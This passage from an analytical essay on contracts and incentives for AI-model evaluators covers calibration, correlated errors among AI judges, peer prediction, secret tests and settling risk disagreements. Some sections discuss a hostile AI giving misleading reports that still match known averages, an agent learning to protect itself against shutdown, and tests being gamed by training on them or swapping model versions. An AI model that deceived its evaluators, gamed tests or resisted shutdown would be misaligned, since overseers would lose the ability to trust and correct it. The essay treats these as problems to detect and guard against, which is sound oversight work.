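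Sreenivas and Larson assume that the buyer can check answers at no cost, which is reasonable for maths but not for a search that may have missed an unknown flaw. A contract for an AI evaluator would therefore have to apply the share to planted flaws. An evaluation organisation can avoid much of the problem by running the model on its own computers, where it can see which version is running and for how long.

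All three contracts depend on a good measure of quality. Agreement with the developer's staff is as poor a measure for AI evaluators as it is for people. If a candid model agrees with staff 70% of the time and a cheaper, more flattering one agrees 90% of the time, a bonus for agreement, however large, would not give a supplier a reason to offer the candid model.

### What training rewards

Training an AI evaluator offers more control than any contract with a person. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that people can program or train an AI agent's objective, whereas an employer has to work with the objective an employee already has. A trainer could show the system many cases with known answers, ask for a probability each time and use a scoring rule as the reward.

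Replacing pay with training reward removes two difficulties with human evaluators. A logarithmic scoring rule can leave a small nonprofit owing more than it can pay, but a large negative reward in training doesn't bankrupt anyone. The system also has no savings to protect, so the trainer doesn't have to compensate it for uncertain income. The trainer still needs known answers to score the system against, and rare catastrophes don't provide them.

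Training also gives the system something like a prior. If half the models in its training set had flaws, it may learn to treat flaws as common. After a positive test with a likelihood ratio of 5, it would estimate the probability of a flaw at about 83%, while a developer with a prior of 2% would estimate it at 9%. The developer can correct for this difference only if the vendor reveals how common flaws were in the training set. It can then divide the system's odds after the test (5 to 1) by the odds of a flaw in the training set (1 to 1) to recover the likelihood ratio of 5, and apply its own prior.

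The vendor's interests can affect the evaluation at this stage too. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen argue that AI agents may take on their provider's trade-off between quality and cost, through design or training. Their example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which became worse at complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, traced this to letting the model set its own thinking time and changing the default effort setting to medium. This is evidence about the vendor's choices more than about the model's aims, and some users may have welcomed faster answers. But a similar update during an evaluation could make the search less thorough without anyone telling the developer. The contract should therefore fix the model version and effort setting throughout the evaluation.

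### Promises in the instructions

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, defines an incentive as something that the user can set and the agent can observe, that depends on verified results, and that changes what the agent can do or receive. A token budget that grows after verified good work would qualify, as would wider permission to use tools. Su argues that a promise in a prompt, such as a promised bonus, is not an incentive, because it leaves the agent's options and payoffs unchanged. It could still affect the model's behaviour, but only as any other wording might.

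Su tested this on 60 office tasks, such as finding a free slot in several calendars, with two models and 240 runs. In half the prompts, Su told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. With resources fixed, the success rate was 87% with this message and 90% without it, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.62). Su also gave the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with a larger thinking budget and allowed a second attempt at any task after a failed check. The success rate then rose to 100% with either prompt, at four to five times the cost.

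The first result is weak evidence that promises don't work. Most of the tasks were so easy that the message couldn't improve the results. Of the 15 hardest, the model solved nine without the message and eight with it. Su ran each combination only once, and none of the tasks involved evaluating another model. The second result shows that a stronger model with another try solves more problems, but this isn't a response to an incentive, since neither model had to earn the extra resources. Su's evidence for contracts that reward an agent over time comes from a simulation in which Su programmed the agent to respond to rewards.

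Developers can test how incentives affect an AI evaluator by giving it the same evidence many times in fresh sessions and changing only the terms, which is impossible with a person. If its average risk estimate is 20% under neutral instructions and 10% when the instructions promise a reward for a successful release, the wording is affecting the estimate. Developers should then remove the promise and check whether subtler hints about the desired answer have the same effect.

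Su also warns that if continued operation is made valuable to an agent, the agent loses something of value when it is shut down, and a capable agent might learn to protect its position. An AI evaluator that had learned to avoid replacement could have the same reason to please the developer as a human evaluator who hopes for another contract. Even without such learning, a developer that keeps the versions it agrees with and discards the others will end up with an agreeable evaluator.

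### When the AI's estimate differs from the developer's

Suppose an AI evaluator puts the risk at 56% and the developer puts it at 9%. The AI may be miscalibrated, meaning its stated probabilities don't match how often things turn out to be true. If it gave 56% in each of 100 cases with known answers and only 30 had flaws, its numbers are too high, and the developer can use those answers to correct them.

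An AI that gives only a verdict may disagree with the developer because it applies a different threshold, and asking it for a probability removes that problem. It may also disagree because it reads the evidence differently. No formula can correct that difference, which may be the AI's most useful contribution.

A developer that treats every disagreement as miscalibration may adjust the AI until it agrees. The mildest adjustment divides all the AI's odds by the same number, and a divisor of about 12 turns 56% into 9% and 20% into 2%. The AI still ranks models in the same order, and anyone who knows the divisor can undo the change. But the developer has removed a warning that the risk was over the limit, without evidence that the warning was wrong.

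Retraining the AI on the developer's own verdicts does more damage. Suppose the AI and the developer's staff each review the same 1,000 records of a model's behaviour, 40 of which are dangerous.

| Who flags the record | Dangerous records | Safe records |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 18 | 6 |
| Only the AI | 12 | 24 |
| Only the staff | 2 | 4 |
| Neither | 8 | 926 |

The AI and the staff disagree about 42 records, 14 of which are dangerous. A developer that investigates every record flagged by either side will find 32 of the 40 dangerous ones. If it retrains the AI to always match the staff's verdicts, the two will flag only 20 dangerous records between them. The retrained AI's verdict will have a likelihood ratio of 1 given the staff's verdict, so it adds no information.

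The retraining would double the number of dangerous records the AI misses, from 10 to 20, but it would look like a success. The AI's agreement with the staff would rise from 96% to 100%, and its true accuracy would rise from 96% to 97% because it would raise 20 fewer false alarms. The developer should therefore calibrate the AI only against planted flaws, later events or independent inspections, and should keep the AI's original estimates alongside the corrected ones.

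### Judges that favour their relatives

An AI judge may be biased towards text that it or a related model wrote. This bias matters most when a developer uses one of its own models to check another, because the judge could miss flaws that an unrelated system would catch. The bias could also distort a vendor's incentives. In the Llama 2 experiment, GPT-4 graded the answers, and no GPT model was among the vendor's choices. If one had been, the bias could have led the vendor to supply it even if another model did better work.

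The bias can be measured, but a single comparison can mislead. Suppose human experts identify 100 dangerous records from the developer's model and 100 from unrelated models. A judge from the developer's own model family flags 60 of the first set and 80 of the second. That 20-point gap might just mean that the developer's records are harder to judge. If an unrelated judge flags 75 and 78 respectively, difficulty explains about 3 points of the gap, and the other 17 suggest favouritism. The developer could then use the unrelated judge, or have a third model rewrite the records in a neutral style and see whether the gap shrinks.

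### Relying on an AI whose aims are unknown

Checking estimates against known averages won't catch an AI that deliberately misleads. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, show this with a medical example. A hospital knows that 40% of patients need a risky treatment. It gives an AI a new attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In truth, everyone in the smaller group needs the treatment and nobody in the larger group does. A hostile AI could report that nobody in the smaller group needs it and two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the known average, but a hospital that followed it would treat only patients who don't need the treatment.

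The proposed remedy is to limit how many cases the AI can influence. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI receives only an attribute that singles out 1% of all patients, it can cause at most 1% to get unnecessary treatment. It can't claim that most of the other 99% need treatment, because that would contradict the known 25%. The limit also means an honest AI can help only 1% of patients.

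When fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment, each additional patient the AI can influence adds equally to the possible harm and the possible benefit. If a wrong treatment does as much harm as a right one does good, the hospital should then rely on the AI fully when the chance that it is hostile is below 50%, and otherwise not at all. Between those proportions, a hostile AI has more ways to lie, and partial reliance can be best. Mistakes in AI evaluation may be much more harmful. By the same reasoning, if a wrong decision does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the developer should rely on the AI only if the chance that it is hostile is below 10%.

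A developer could apply this by letting an AI evaluator clear 100 of 1,000 records on its own while people read the rest, so the AI could wrongly clear at most 100 dangerous records. The approach suits large numbers of small judgements better than a single release decision, because the AI's estimate either changes that decision or doesn't. It also depends on a reliable figure for how common the problem is, and the two sides often disagree about that figure when flaws are rare.

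Fudenberg and Liang also describe research on hiding tests among real tasks. If there are enough tests and a hostile AI can't remember earlier ones, it will either give itself away or behave well to avoid detection. Planted flaws can serve as such tests if the AI can't recognise them.

### Which pay schemes carry over

| Scheme for human evaluators | Effect on the vendor | Equivalent for the AI system |
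|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee with safeguards | Leaves a reason to supply a cheaper model | Limits on who can change its training or instructions |
| Outside appointment | Reduces the reward for pleasing the developer | An outside body picks the model, version and instructions |
| Bounty | Rewards a more thorough search | Training reward for each reproducible flaw |
| Scoring rule | Rewards accuracy where outcomes are known | Training reward for accurate probabilities |
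| Choosing a dissenter | Adds no reason to search harder | A model that reads the evidence differently |

Bounties and scoring rules adapt best to AI evaluators, because a trainer can turn both into rewards. Menus of contracts work on vendors but not on the systems themselves, because an AI system loses no money when it picks a smaller fee and a larger bounty. A human evaluator who makes that choice reveals a belief by putting money at risk. Disagreement may also lead a worried person to search harder to persuade the developer, but with an AI system the extra effort has to come from training, instructions or a larger token budget.

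Safeguards for independence have to cover more for AI evaluators than for human ones, because a developer that can alter an AI evaluator's instructions has a form of editorial control that readers of the report can't see. The evaluation organisation should hold the instructions and publish them with the report, along with the model version, the token budget and the number of runs. If publishing the instructions would help someone misuse the model, it can give them to a second organisation, which can repeat the evaluation and check for similar results.

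## Evaluators who rely on the same evidence

A second organisation that repeats an evaluation and gets the same result confirms that the first followed its procedure, but may add almost no information about the model. In the worked example, a positive test with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises the developer's estimate from 2% to about 9%. Suppose a second evaluator puts the same questions to the same model, gets the same answers and also reports a positive test. A developer that counts this as new evidence will multiply its odds by 5 again, from 0.10 to 0.51, and end up at about 34%. The estimate should stay at about 9%, because the second result was predictable from the first.

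Double counting can also make a model look safer than the evidence supports. Suppose five evaluators each do a full search, with a 50% chance of finding the flaw if it exists, and all find nothing. If their chances of missing it are independent, all five will miss a real flaw only 1 time in 32, so someone who initially put the chance of a flaw at 20% should now put it below 1%. If all five use the same methods and would miss the same flaws, their five reports provide no more evidence than one, and the estimate should fall only to 11%, which is still above the release limit.

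Many cases lie in between. Suppose the second evaluator writes new questions for the same kind of test, and 90% of the flawed models that tested positive the first time would test positive again. So would 60% of the sound models that tested positive by mistake, because something about those models produces false positives on this kind of test. The second positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90 divided by 60, or 1.5, so the developer should raise its probability that the model is flawed from 9% to 13%.

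Evaluators can share evidence without noticing. Two teams may use the same public benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and inherit its mistakes. They may read the same logs, which the developer selected, and both miss whatever the developer left out. They may use the same AI model to sort those logs, or read each other's reports. If an evaluator with no evidence of its own raises its risk estimate after reading an alarming report, the new estimate will look to outsiders like independent confirmation.

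### What a panel is worth

The cost of shared errors is easiest to calculate when a developer averages several estimates. Suppose every evaluator's error has the same variance, which is the average squared size of the error. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance by n. If the errors of each pair have a correlation of r (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), averaging divides the variance only by:

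effective number of evaluators = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent ones. As the panel grows, the equivalent number approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so at 0.5 a panel of any size is equivalent to at most two independent evaluators.

| Evaluators | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
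| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

At $50,000 each, five evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 cost $250,000 but reduce the error less than two independent ones, who cost $100,000. However, the formula leaves out how accurate each evaluator is, and one expert may be worth more than several independent novices.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

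Evaluators who use different AI models may expect those models to make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

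Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, that figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so shared error doesn't explain the whole difference. But if one AI reviewer overlooks a flaw, many others may overlook it too.

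Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared error, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how far agreement exceeded what the models' accuracy would predict. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Goel and colleagues warn that as flaws get harder to find, people may rely more on AI judges while those judges become more likely to miss the same flaws.

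Two papers from 2026 apply the effective-number formula to panels of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and a larger panel of this kind could be equivalent to at most about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel.

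Kohli also tried cleverer ways of weighting the votes, but they recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through its shared errors. These figures may overstate the problem, because the study counted an answer as right if most of 100 human annotators chose it. The annotators were themselves divided on some items, so nine models that disagreed with the majority may have shared a defensible reading.

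In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges which of two answers was better. Their results on one set of 400 pairs show that judges' independence and accuracy do not always go together.

| Panel | Average correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
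| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models came from different companies, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding weaker models doubled the six-model panel's effective number of independent judges, but the panel of three leading models was still the most accurate. On a second dataset, about safety, the leading models were right only about 71% of the time, and the mixed panel did best, at 71.3% against 68.0% for the panel of three. A developer can therefore gain from adding a weaker judge that makes different errors mainly where its best judges often fail.

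Shared errors can also make a chance difference look real. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges compare good and bad answers in many samples of 100 pairs. They found a statistically significant difference in 79% of the samples when they treated all 1,000 votes in a sample as separate evidence, but in 52% when they counted each pair once. An evaluator who counts every vote separately claims more certainty than the data support.

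The average correlation can mislead. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average may fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable. All these tests used short questions with known answers, and none measured human evaluation teams or searches for rare flaws. The results are therefore a reason to measure a panel's correlation directly rather than infer it from these results.

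### Paying evaluators to agree

Unlike a scoring rule, peer prediction doesn't need a known outcome. It pays evaluators according to how their reports compare with one another.

In its simplest form, the method pays evaluators for agreeing with each other. Suppose two evaluators classify the same records of a model's behaviour as dangerous or safe, and half the records are dangerous. Careful reading takes $1 of effort per record and gives the right answer 80% of the time, and the evaluators' mistakes are independent. Each earns $10 whenever they agree. If both read carefully, they are both right on 64% of records and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68% and each keeps an average of $5.80 per record after the cost of effort. An evaluator who guesses while the other reads carefully agrees half the time and averages $5 per record. Each therefore does best by working carefully and honestly,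 as long as the other does too.

But the evaluators can also see how long each record is. Suppose half the records are longer than a page, and length is unrelated to danger. If both evaluators call every long record dangerous and every short one safe, they always agree, and each earns $10 without reading anything. If one went back to reading carefully, that evaluator would agree with the other only half the time and keep $4. The scheme therefore rewards evaluators for sharing a worthless signal and penalises either of them for looking for a better one.

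Later schemes subtract the agreement expected by chance, so evaluators can't earn money by calling everything safe. They can still earn more by judging records by length than by reading them carefully. In the example, chance agreement is 50%, so two careful readers earn $1.80 per record before accounting for effort (68% minus 50%, times $10), while two who go by length earn $5.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that no scheme of this type avoids the problem in every setting if it bases payment only on the reports and the payer doesn't know in advance how the evaluators' signals are distributed. Suppose a signal that takes little effort to get follows the same statistical pattern across evaluators as one that takes more work. The payer sees the same pattern of reports either way and has to pay the same, so every evaluator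 is better off skipping the work. In some experiments with people, participants reported honestly, but in another they settled on uninformative answers.

One reply, proposed in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018), is to ask evaluators for their own view and for a prediction of what less informed evaluators will say. This assumes that someone who has read a record carefully can usually tell what a person who only glanced at it would conclude, while the person who glanced can't predict the careful reader's conclusion. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) cites an experiment in which people's knowledge followed this pattern. The assumption is less plausible for evaluators with different specialisms, since an expert on hacking may have no idea what a biologist would see at a glance.

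Checking some reports against the truth is simpler. In the scheme that Gao and colleagues prefer, the payer checks a random share of the work, pays for accuracy on that share and pays a flat amount for the rest. Suppose a trusted expert establishes the truth about some records, and the developer pays $10 for each of these that the evaluator got right. Careful reading raises the chance of being right from 50% to 80%, which adds $3 to the expected pay for a checked record. If the developer checks one record in three, careful reading earns the evaluator an average of $1 more per record, which covers the $1 of effort whatever the other evaluators do.

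If the developer also pays evaluators for agreeing on the unchecked records, it has to check more records to make careful reading worthwhile. An evaluator whose colleague judges records by length loses half of those agreement payments by reading carefully, so the developer would have to check 75% of records. Even if both evaluators could switch to careful reading together, it would have to check about 68% before they both preferred to. Gao and colleagues prove, under fairly mild conditions, that none of the peer prediction schemes of this kind they knew of reduces the number of checks needed. A developer that can plant flaws or order second inspections therefore has no reason to pay its evaluators for agreeing.

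Peer prediction may have more of a future in training AI evaluators. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps a separate "expert" model predict another model's answer:

score = log(probability of the other answer, given this one) − log(probability of the other answer alone)

Researchers took a model that earlier training had made deceptive and retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers. This restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the expert model had about a sixtieth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A small model asked to judge answers directly did worse than random guessing when the answers came from deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

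The mathematical guarantee behind the method is weaker when people disagree about risk. The standard proof that honest reporting is the best strategy assumes that everyone has the same prior. Qiu and colleagues show that honest reporting is still approximately the best strategy when priors differ, provided that the participants and experts are numerous and drawn from the same varied population. A developer with three evaluators has too few to meet that condition. Their theory also assumes that each participant has a single private answer to report or distort, so it doesn't cover a group that settles on reporting a signal that takes little effort to obtain.

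Paying evaluators when their answers match works especially badly on a panel chosen for its disagreements. Suppose a worried evaluator finds a record dangerous but knows that a calmer colleague will call such a record safe 70% of the time. If each match pays $10, the evaluator can expect $3 for calling the record dangerous and $7 for calling it safe.

### Evaluators consulted one after another

Evaluators may also try to match the developer's view. *Sequential Solicitation of Costly Information* (Shen, 2025) models a client who consults several advisers and then hires one of them to carry out that adviser's recommendation. Each adviser can pay to investigate, and only the one who gets the job earns anything. The client also has some private evidence. The model fits an evaluator that hopes for follow-on work much better than one on a fixed fee with no other business at stake.

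An adviser whose recommendation matches the client's final choice competes for the job with everyone else who recommended it. Honest advice is more likely to match, but an adviser who goes against its own evidence may have fewer rivals if it does match. When the advisers and the client agree on how reliable the client's evidence is, the better chance of matching outweighs the prospect of fewer rivals, and Shen proves that advisers will investigate and report honestly if investigating is cheap enough.

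This can fail when the advisers think the client is overconfident. Suppose there are four advisers, each of whose evidence is right 70% of the time, and the client believes its own evidence is right 90% of the time. The client will then follow its own evidence if even one adviser agrees with it. If the advisers also accept the 90% figure, an honest adviser has a 25% chance of getting the job, and one who recommends the opposite of what it found has a 15% chance. If they think the true figure is only 60%, reversing the finding gives a 25.4% chance, slightly better than honesty. Reversing helps because when the client is wrong, most of the adviser's rivals will say so and lose the job to whoever agrees with the client.

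Adding a fifth adviser makes honesty the better strategy again in this example. The client now follows its own evidence only if at least two advisers support it, so an honest adviser has a 20% chance of getting the job and a dishonest one about 16%. Shen proves that enough advisers will always solve the problem if investigating is cheap. But the proof assumes that each adviser's evidence is independent, which isn't true of five evaluators who read the same logs. Barring evaluators from follow-on work would usually be cheaper for a developer than hiring more of them.

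Shen also finds that the client should tell each adviser nothing about what earlier ones said. If an adviser learned that it was last and that the earlier opinions had left the decision open, it would know the client would accept whatever it recommended, so it would have no reason to investigate. An adviser that doesn't know its position has to allow for the possibility that it came early and that its evidence will matter. The client should also stop consulting advisers as soon as the remaining ones couldn't change its decision, since this gives each adviser it does consult a better chance of getting the job and so more reason to work.

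### Tests that the developer can see

A developer can see an evaluator's test questions as well as the results, and this may ruin the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that outside evaluators commonly access a model through an interface that the developer runs. The developer can therefore record the questions and later train a model on them. Some developers offer not to keep such data, but evaluators have no good way to verify this.

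Suppose a test flags 80% of flawed models and 5% of sound ones. An evaluator who thinks a model has a 20% chance of being flawed should lower that estimate to 5% if the model passes. Now suppose the developer has trained its models on the test questions, so that half of the flawed models that would have failed now pass. A pass should then lower the estimate only to about 14%, which is still above the 10% limit. Evaluators who rely on this test and don't know about the training will all clear the model when they shouldn't.

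Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The company's cars contained software that recognised an official test from the steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure, and ran the emission controls at full strength only during those tests. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout. It could supply one version for testing and release another. A unique identifier for each version would help guard against this without revealing how the developer built the model.

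If evaluators hide a test from the developer, the developer can't point out that a question has the wrong answer or that the test measures something harmless, so it has grounds to discount an alarming result. It also can't help the evaluators. After the organisation now called METR tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide much of this help by giving evaluators wider access and more information, even if evaluators then waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knows. To reassure the public about tests it can't see, they suggest accrediting evaluators and keeping a test only as secret as its subject requires.

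They also consider ways to protect both sides. A neutral intermediary could watch the whole evaluation and tell each party only what it needs to know, but the developer would have to give up some control and everyone would have to trust the intermediary. Cryptography might one day prove that nobody recorded the questions, but they know of no work that achieves this. Secure hardware has reached the demonstration stage, but the demonstration handled only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

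The intermediary is the only one of these options that a contract could use now, and it can be combined with partial disclosure. Suppose an evaluator uses 500 secret questions. Once the results are final, the intermediary picks 100 at random and shows them to the developer with the model's answers. If the developer shows that 5 of the 100 have faulty answer keys, both sides can expect that about 25 of the 500 do and work out whether that many could change the result. The evaluator then retires the 100 disclosed questions and keeps the other 400 for the next model.

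### Terms that keep the evidence separate

A developer that hires three evaluators should have each of them work from different evidence. The contracts can give each evaluator a different random sample of the model's records, drawn from the complete set by someone other than the developer. They can also require each evaluator to write its own test questions and to sort the records with an AI model different from one another's. Leading models from different companies share many errors, so at least one evaluator should also have people read part of its sample.

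Some overlap between evaluators' work is worth paying for because it shows how independent they are. Suppose a third party plants the same 20 flaws for two evaluators, and each misses 10. If their errors were independent, they would have about 5 misses in common. If they have 9 in common, the correlation between their errors is 0.8 (the 45% of flaws that both missed, minus the 25% expected by chance, divided by 25%), and the pair is worth about 1.1 independent evaluators. Twenty flaws give only a rough estimate, but such a result is a good reason to replace one of the two instead of hiring a third with the same methods.

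Each evaluator should file its first report under seal with a third party, before it sees the other evaluators' reports or the developer's own estimate. It can then read them and revise its report, as long as the record includes both versions and the evaluator's reasons for any change. The drawback is that one team may spend a week looking for something another has already found. An evaluator that finds an urgent danger should still tell the developer at once, and the third party can note who knew of it from then on.

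Finally, each report should list the tests, logs, AI judges and earlier reports that the evaluator relied on, and give a likelihood ratio for each main piece of evidence. Suppose one evaluator reports the positive test (likelihood ratio 5) and a suspicious pattern in the logs (2), and another reports the same test (5) and its interviews with staff (3). If the three pieces of evidence are independent, the developer should multiply 5, 2 and 3 to get 30, raising its estimate from 2% to 38%. Without the lists, it might multiply the evaluators' totals of 10 and 15, counting the test twice, and arrive at 75%.

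## Settling disagreements over findings and publication

A developer and an evaluator can disagree about how risky a model is, what the evaluator may publish, and what the developer must do in response. Evidence can narrow the first disagreement, but settling the other two depends on the contract or on someone with authority over both sides. Contract terms on publication and response are easier to agree on before anyone knows what the evaluator will find.

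### Why shared evidence leaves a gap

Taking the logarithm of the odds turns Bayes' rule into addition:

log-odds after the signal = log-odds before the signal + log(likelihood ratio)

When two people agree on a test result's likelihood ratio, the result adds the same amount to both their log-odds, so the gap between their log-odds never changes. In the worked example, the evaluator's odds stay about 12 times the developer's. Their probabilities eventually converge, because neither can rise above 100%. Each positive test in this table has a likelihood ratio of 5 and is independent of the others.

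| Positive tests | Developer | Evaluator | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 20% | 18 |
| 1 | 9% | 56% | 46 |
| 2 | 34% | 86% | 52 |
| 3 | 72% | 97% | 25 |
| 4 | 93% | 99% | 7 |

The gap between the two sides' probability estimates widens before it narrows, even when both update honestly. A developer that sees it grow from 18 points to 46 after one test may suspect the evaluator of exaggerating. By the second positive test, both sides want to hold the model back, although their estimates are further apart than ever.

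The two sides will converge in this way only if they interpret each test result the same way. If the developer gives each positive result a likelihood ratio of only 2, three of them raise its estimate to 14%, while the evaluator's still rises to 97%. The evaluator's odds are then about 190 times the developer's. More tests of that kind will widen this gap in log-odds, so the two sides should first investigate why they interpret the results differently.

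### Agreeing in advance on what would change the decision

If, before testing, both sides commit to a likelihood ratio for each possible result, they can also work out which tests could settle the decision.

| Result | Developer | Evaluator | Same side of the 10% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexpensive test, positive | 9% | 56% | No |
| Inexpensive test, negative | 1.6% | 16% | No |
| Full search, flaw demonstrated | 91% | 99% | Yes |
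| Full search, nothing found | 1% | 11% | No |
| Two independent full searches, nothing found | 0.5% | 6% | Yes |

Neither result of the inexpensive test can settle the decision on its own. Two independent full searches always settle it, and they cost $40,000 in effort, or $20,000 if the first one finds the flaw. A developer that knew this in advance might skip the inexpensive test and commission the searches.

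If only inexpensive tests are available, the two sides can agree in the contract when to stop testing. Both will want to hold the model back once the combined likelihood ratio exceeds about 5.4, and both will accept a release once it falls below about 0.44. Two positive results in a row are enough to cross the upper threshold, and four negative results in a row are enough to cross the lower. While the ratio is between the thresholds, they keep testing until they reach an agreed maximum.

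The two sides will still agree to release a dangerous model if all their tests miss its flaw. When a model is flawed, two full searches will both miss the flaw one time in four, and four inexpensive tests will all come back negative 32% of the time.

Splitting an estimate into steps can also show where the two sides disagree. Suppose the developer's 2% is a 20% chance that the model has a hidden aim, multiplied by a 10% chance that the aim would survive the developer's final round of training. The evaluator's 20% is 25% multiplied by 80% for the same two steps. They almost agree on whether the model has a hidden aim, so another search for one would be a poor use of money. An experiment on whether such an aim survives training would address their main disagreement.

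### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such tests for a much larger question, how likely AI is to cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the project, an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. For eight weeks in 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI discussed the question with 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds.

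| Median estimate | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The worried group's odds started about 330 times higher than the sceptics' and finished about 210 times higher. One of the most promising cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that a leading model could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' forecasts implied that resolving even one of the best cruxes would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

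The researchers found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other, or that they expected very different things from AI in the next few years. They disagreed more about the long run, and about how much proof a claim of unprecedented danger requires. Their disagreement also depended on how the harm was defined. When the question covered a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the median estimates were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

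The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how typical this is. Its question was also harder to settle than those in most evaluation contracts. A flaw in a particular model may be found within months, and estimates of 2% and 20% are far closer than 0.12% and 20%. Three independent positive tests like those in the table would raise even the typical sceptic's estimate to 13%, but nobody has a test that good for catastrophe by 2100.

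Later evidence has not shown which camp to trust. In 2025 the institute checked the near-term forecasts from an earlier tournament in 2022. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. But people who did better on near-term questions were not noticeably more or less worried about the long term.

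METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* found small rogue deployments plausible inside AI companies, which relates to the crux about replication. A sceptic could fairly reply that running unnoticed inside a company for a while doesn't show that an AI could survive outside it. The collaboration's participants would have had to agree beforehand whether such a finding counted.

### Deciding with two estimates

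If the developer and evaluator still disagree when they run out of evidence or reach the launch date, someone has to decide with two different risk estimates. If they average the estimates, which looks fair, the result depends on which quantity they average.

| Rule | No test yet (2% and 20%) | After a positive test (9% and 56%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 11%, hold back | 32%, hold back |
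| Average the log-odds | 7%, release | 26%, hold back |
| Stop if either estimate exceeds 10% | Hold back | Hold back |
| Follow the developer | Release | Release |

Unlike averaging probabilities, averaging log-odds has the advantage of giving the same answer whether the two sides average before or after seeing a test result. If they average their prior probabilities to 11% and then apply the positive test, they get 38%, but if they average their probabilities after the test, they get 32%.

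But averaging log-odds is easier to manipulate. A developer that wants to release the model after the positive test can bring the combined figure below 10% by reporting 0.9% instead of the 9% it believes. If the two sides average probabilities, the evaluator's 56% keeps the result at 28% or more even if the developer reports zero. The evaluator can exaggerate too, so either method needs some reward for accuracy.

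Stopping if either estimate exceeds the limit is simple and hard for the developer to manipulate. It is also the most cautious rule, and each added evaluator makes it more so, because someone on a large panel will nearly always give an estimate over the limit. Like any veto, it gives a worried evaluator little reason to search. Under a better version, an estimate over the limit would trigger a temporary stop and a paid second independent search, with an agreed date for the final decision.

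A board can also ask how much trust it would have to place in the evaluator before holding the model back became the better choice. If it takes a weighted average of the probabilities, that weight is:

(limit − developer's estimate) ÷ (evaluator's estimate − developer's estimate)

Before any test, this is 8 divided by 18, or 44%, so the board has to find the two sides almost equally credible before it overrules the developer. After the positive test it is only 1.6%. The developer's own estimate is now so close to the limit that releasing the model makes sense only if the board gives the evaluator's view almost no weight. The board can make this calculation without deciding who is right.

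The board may not be neutral, because its members answer for the company's finances as well as its safety, and they hear from the chief executive far more often than from an evaluator. An outside panel avoids some of this, but its members have priors too, and if they start at 2% they will tend to agree with the developer. Both sides should therefore choose the panel before they have a dispute, for instance by naming one member each and letting those two pick the third.

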